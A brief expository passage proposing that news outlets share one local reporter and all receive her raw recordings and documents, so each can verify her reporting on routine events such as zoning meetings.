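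Bystanders with phones now record events that no reporter attended, but they rarely record routine local news such as zoning meetings. To cover that news, outlets could share one reporter and all receive her full recording and documents along with her article. They would still depend on her being in the right place, but each could use the recording and documents to catch her mistakes, which it couldn't do with only the finished story.
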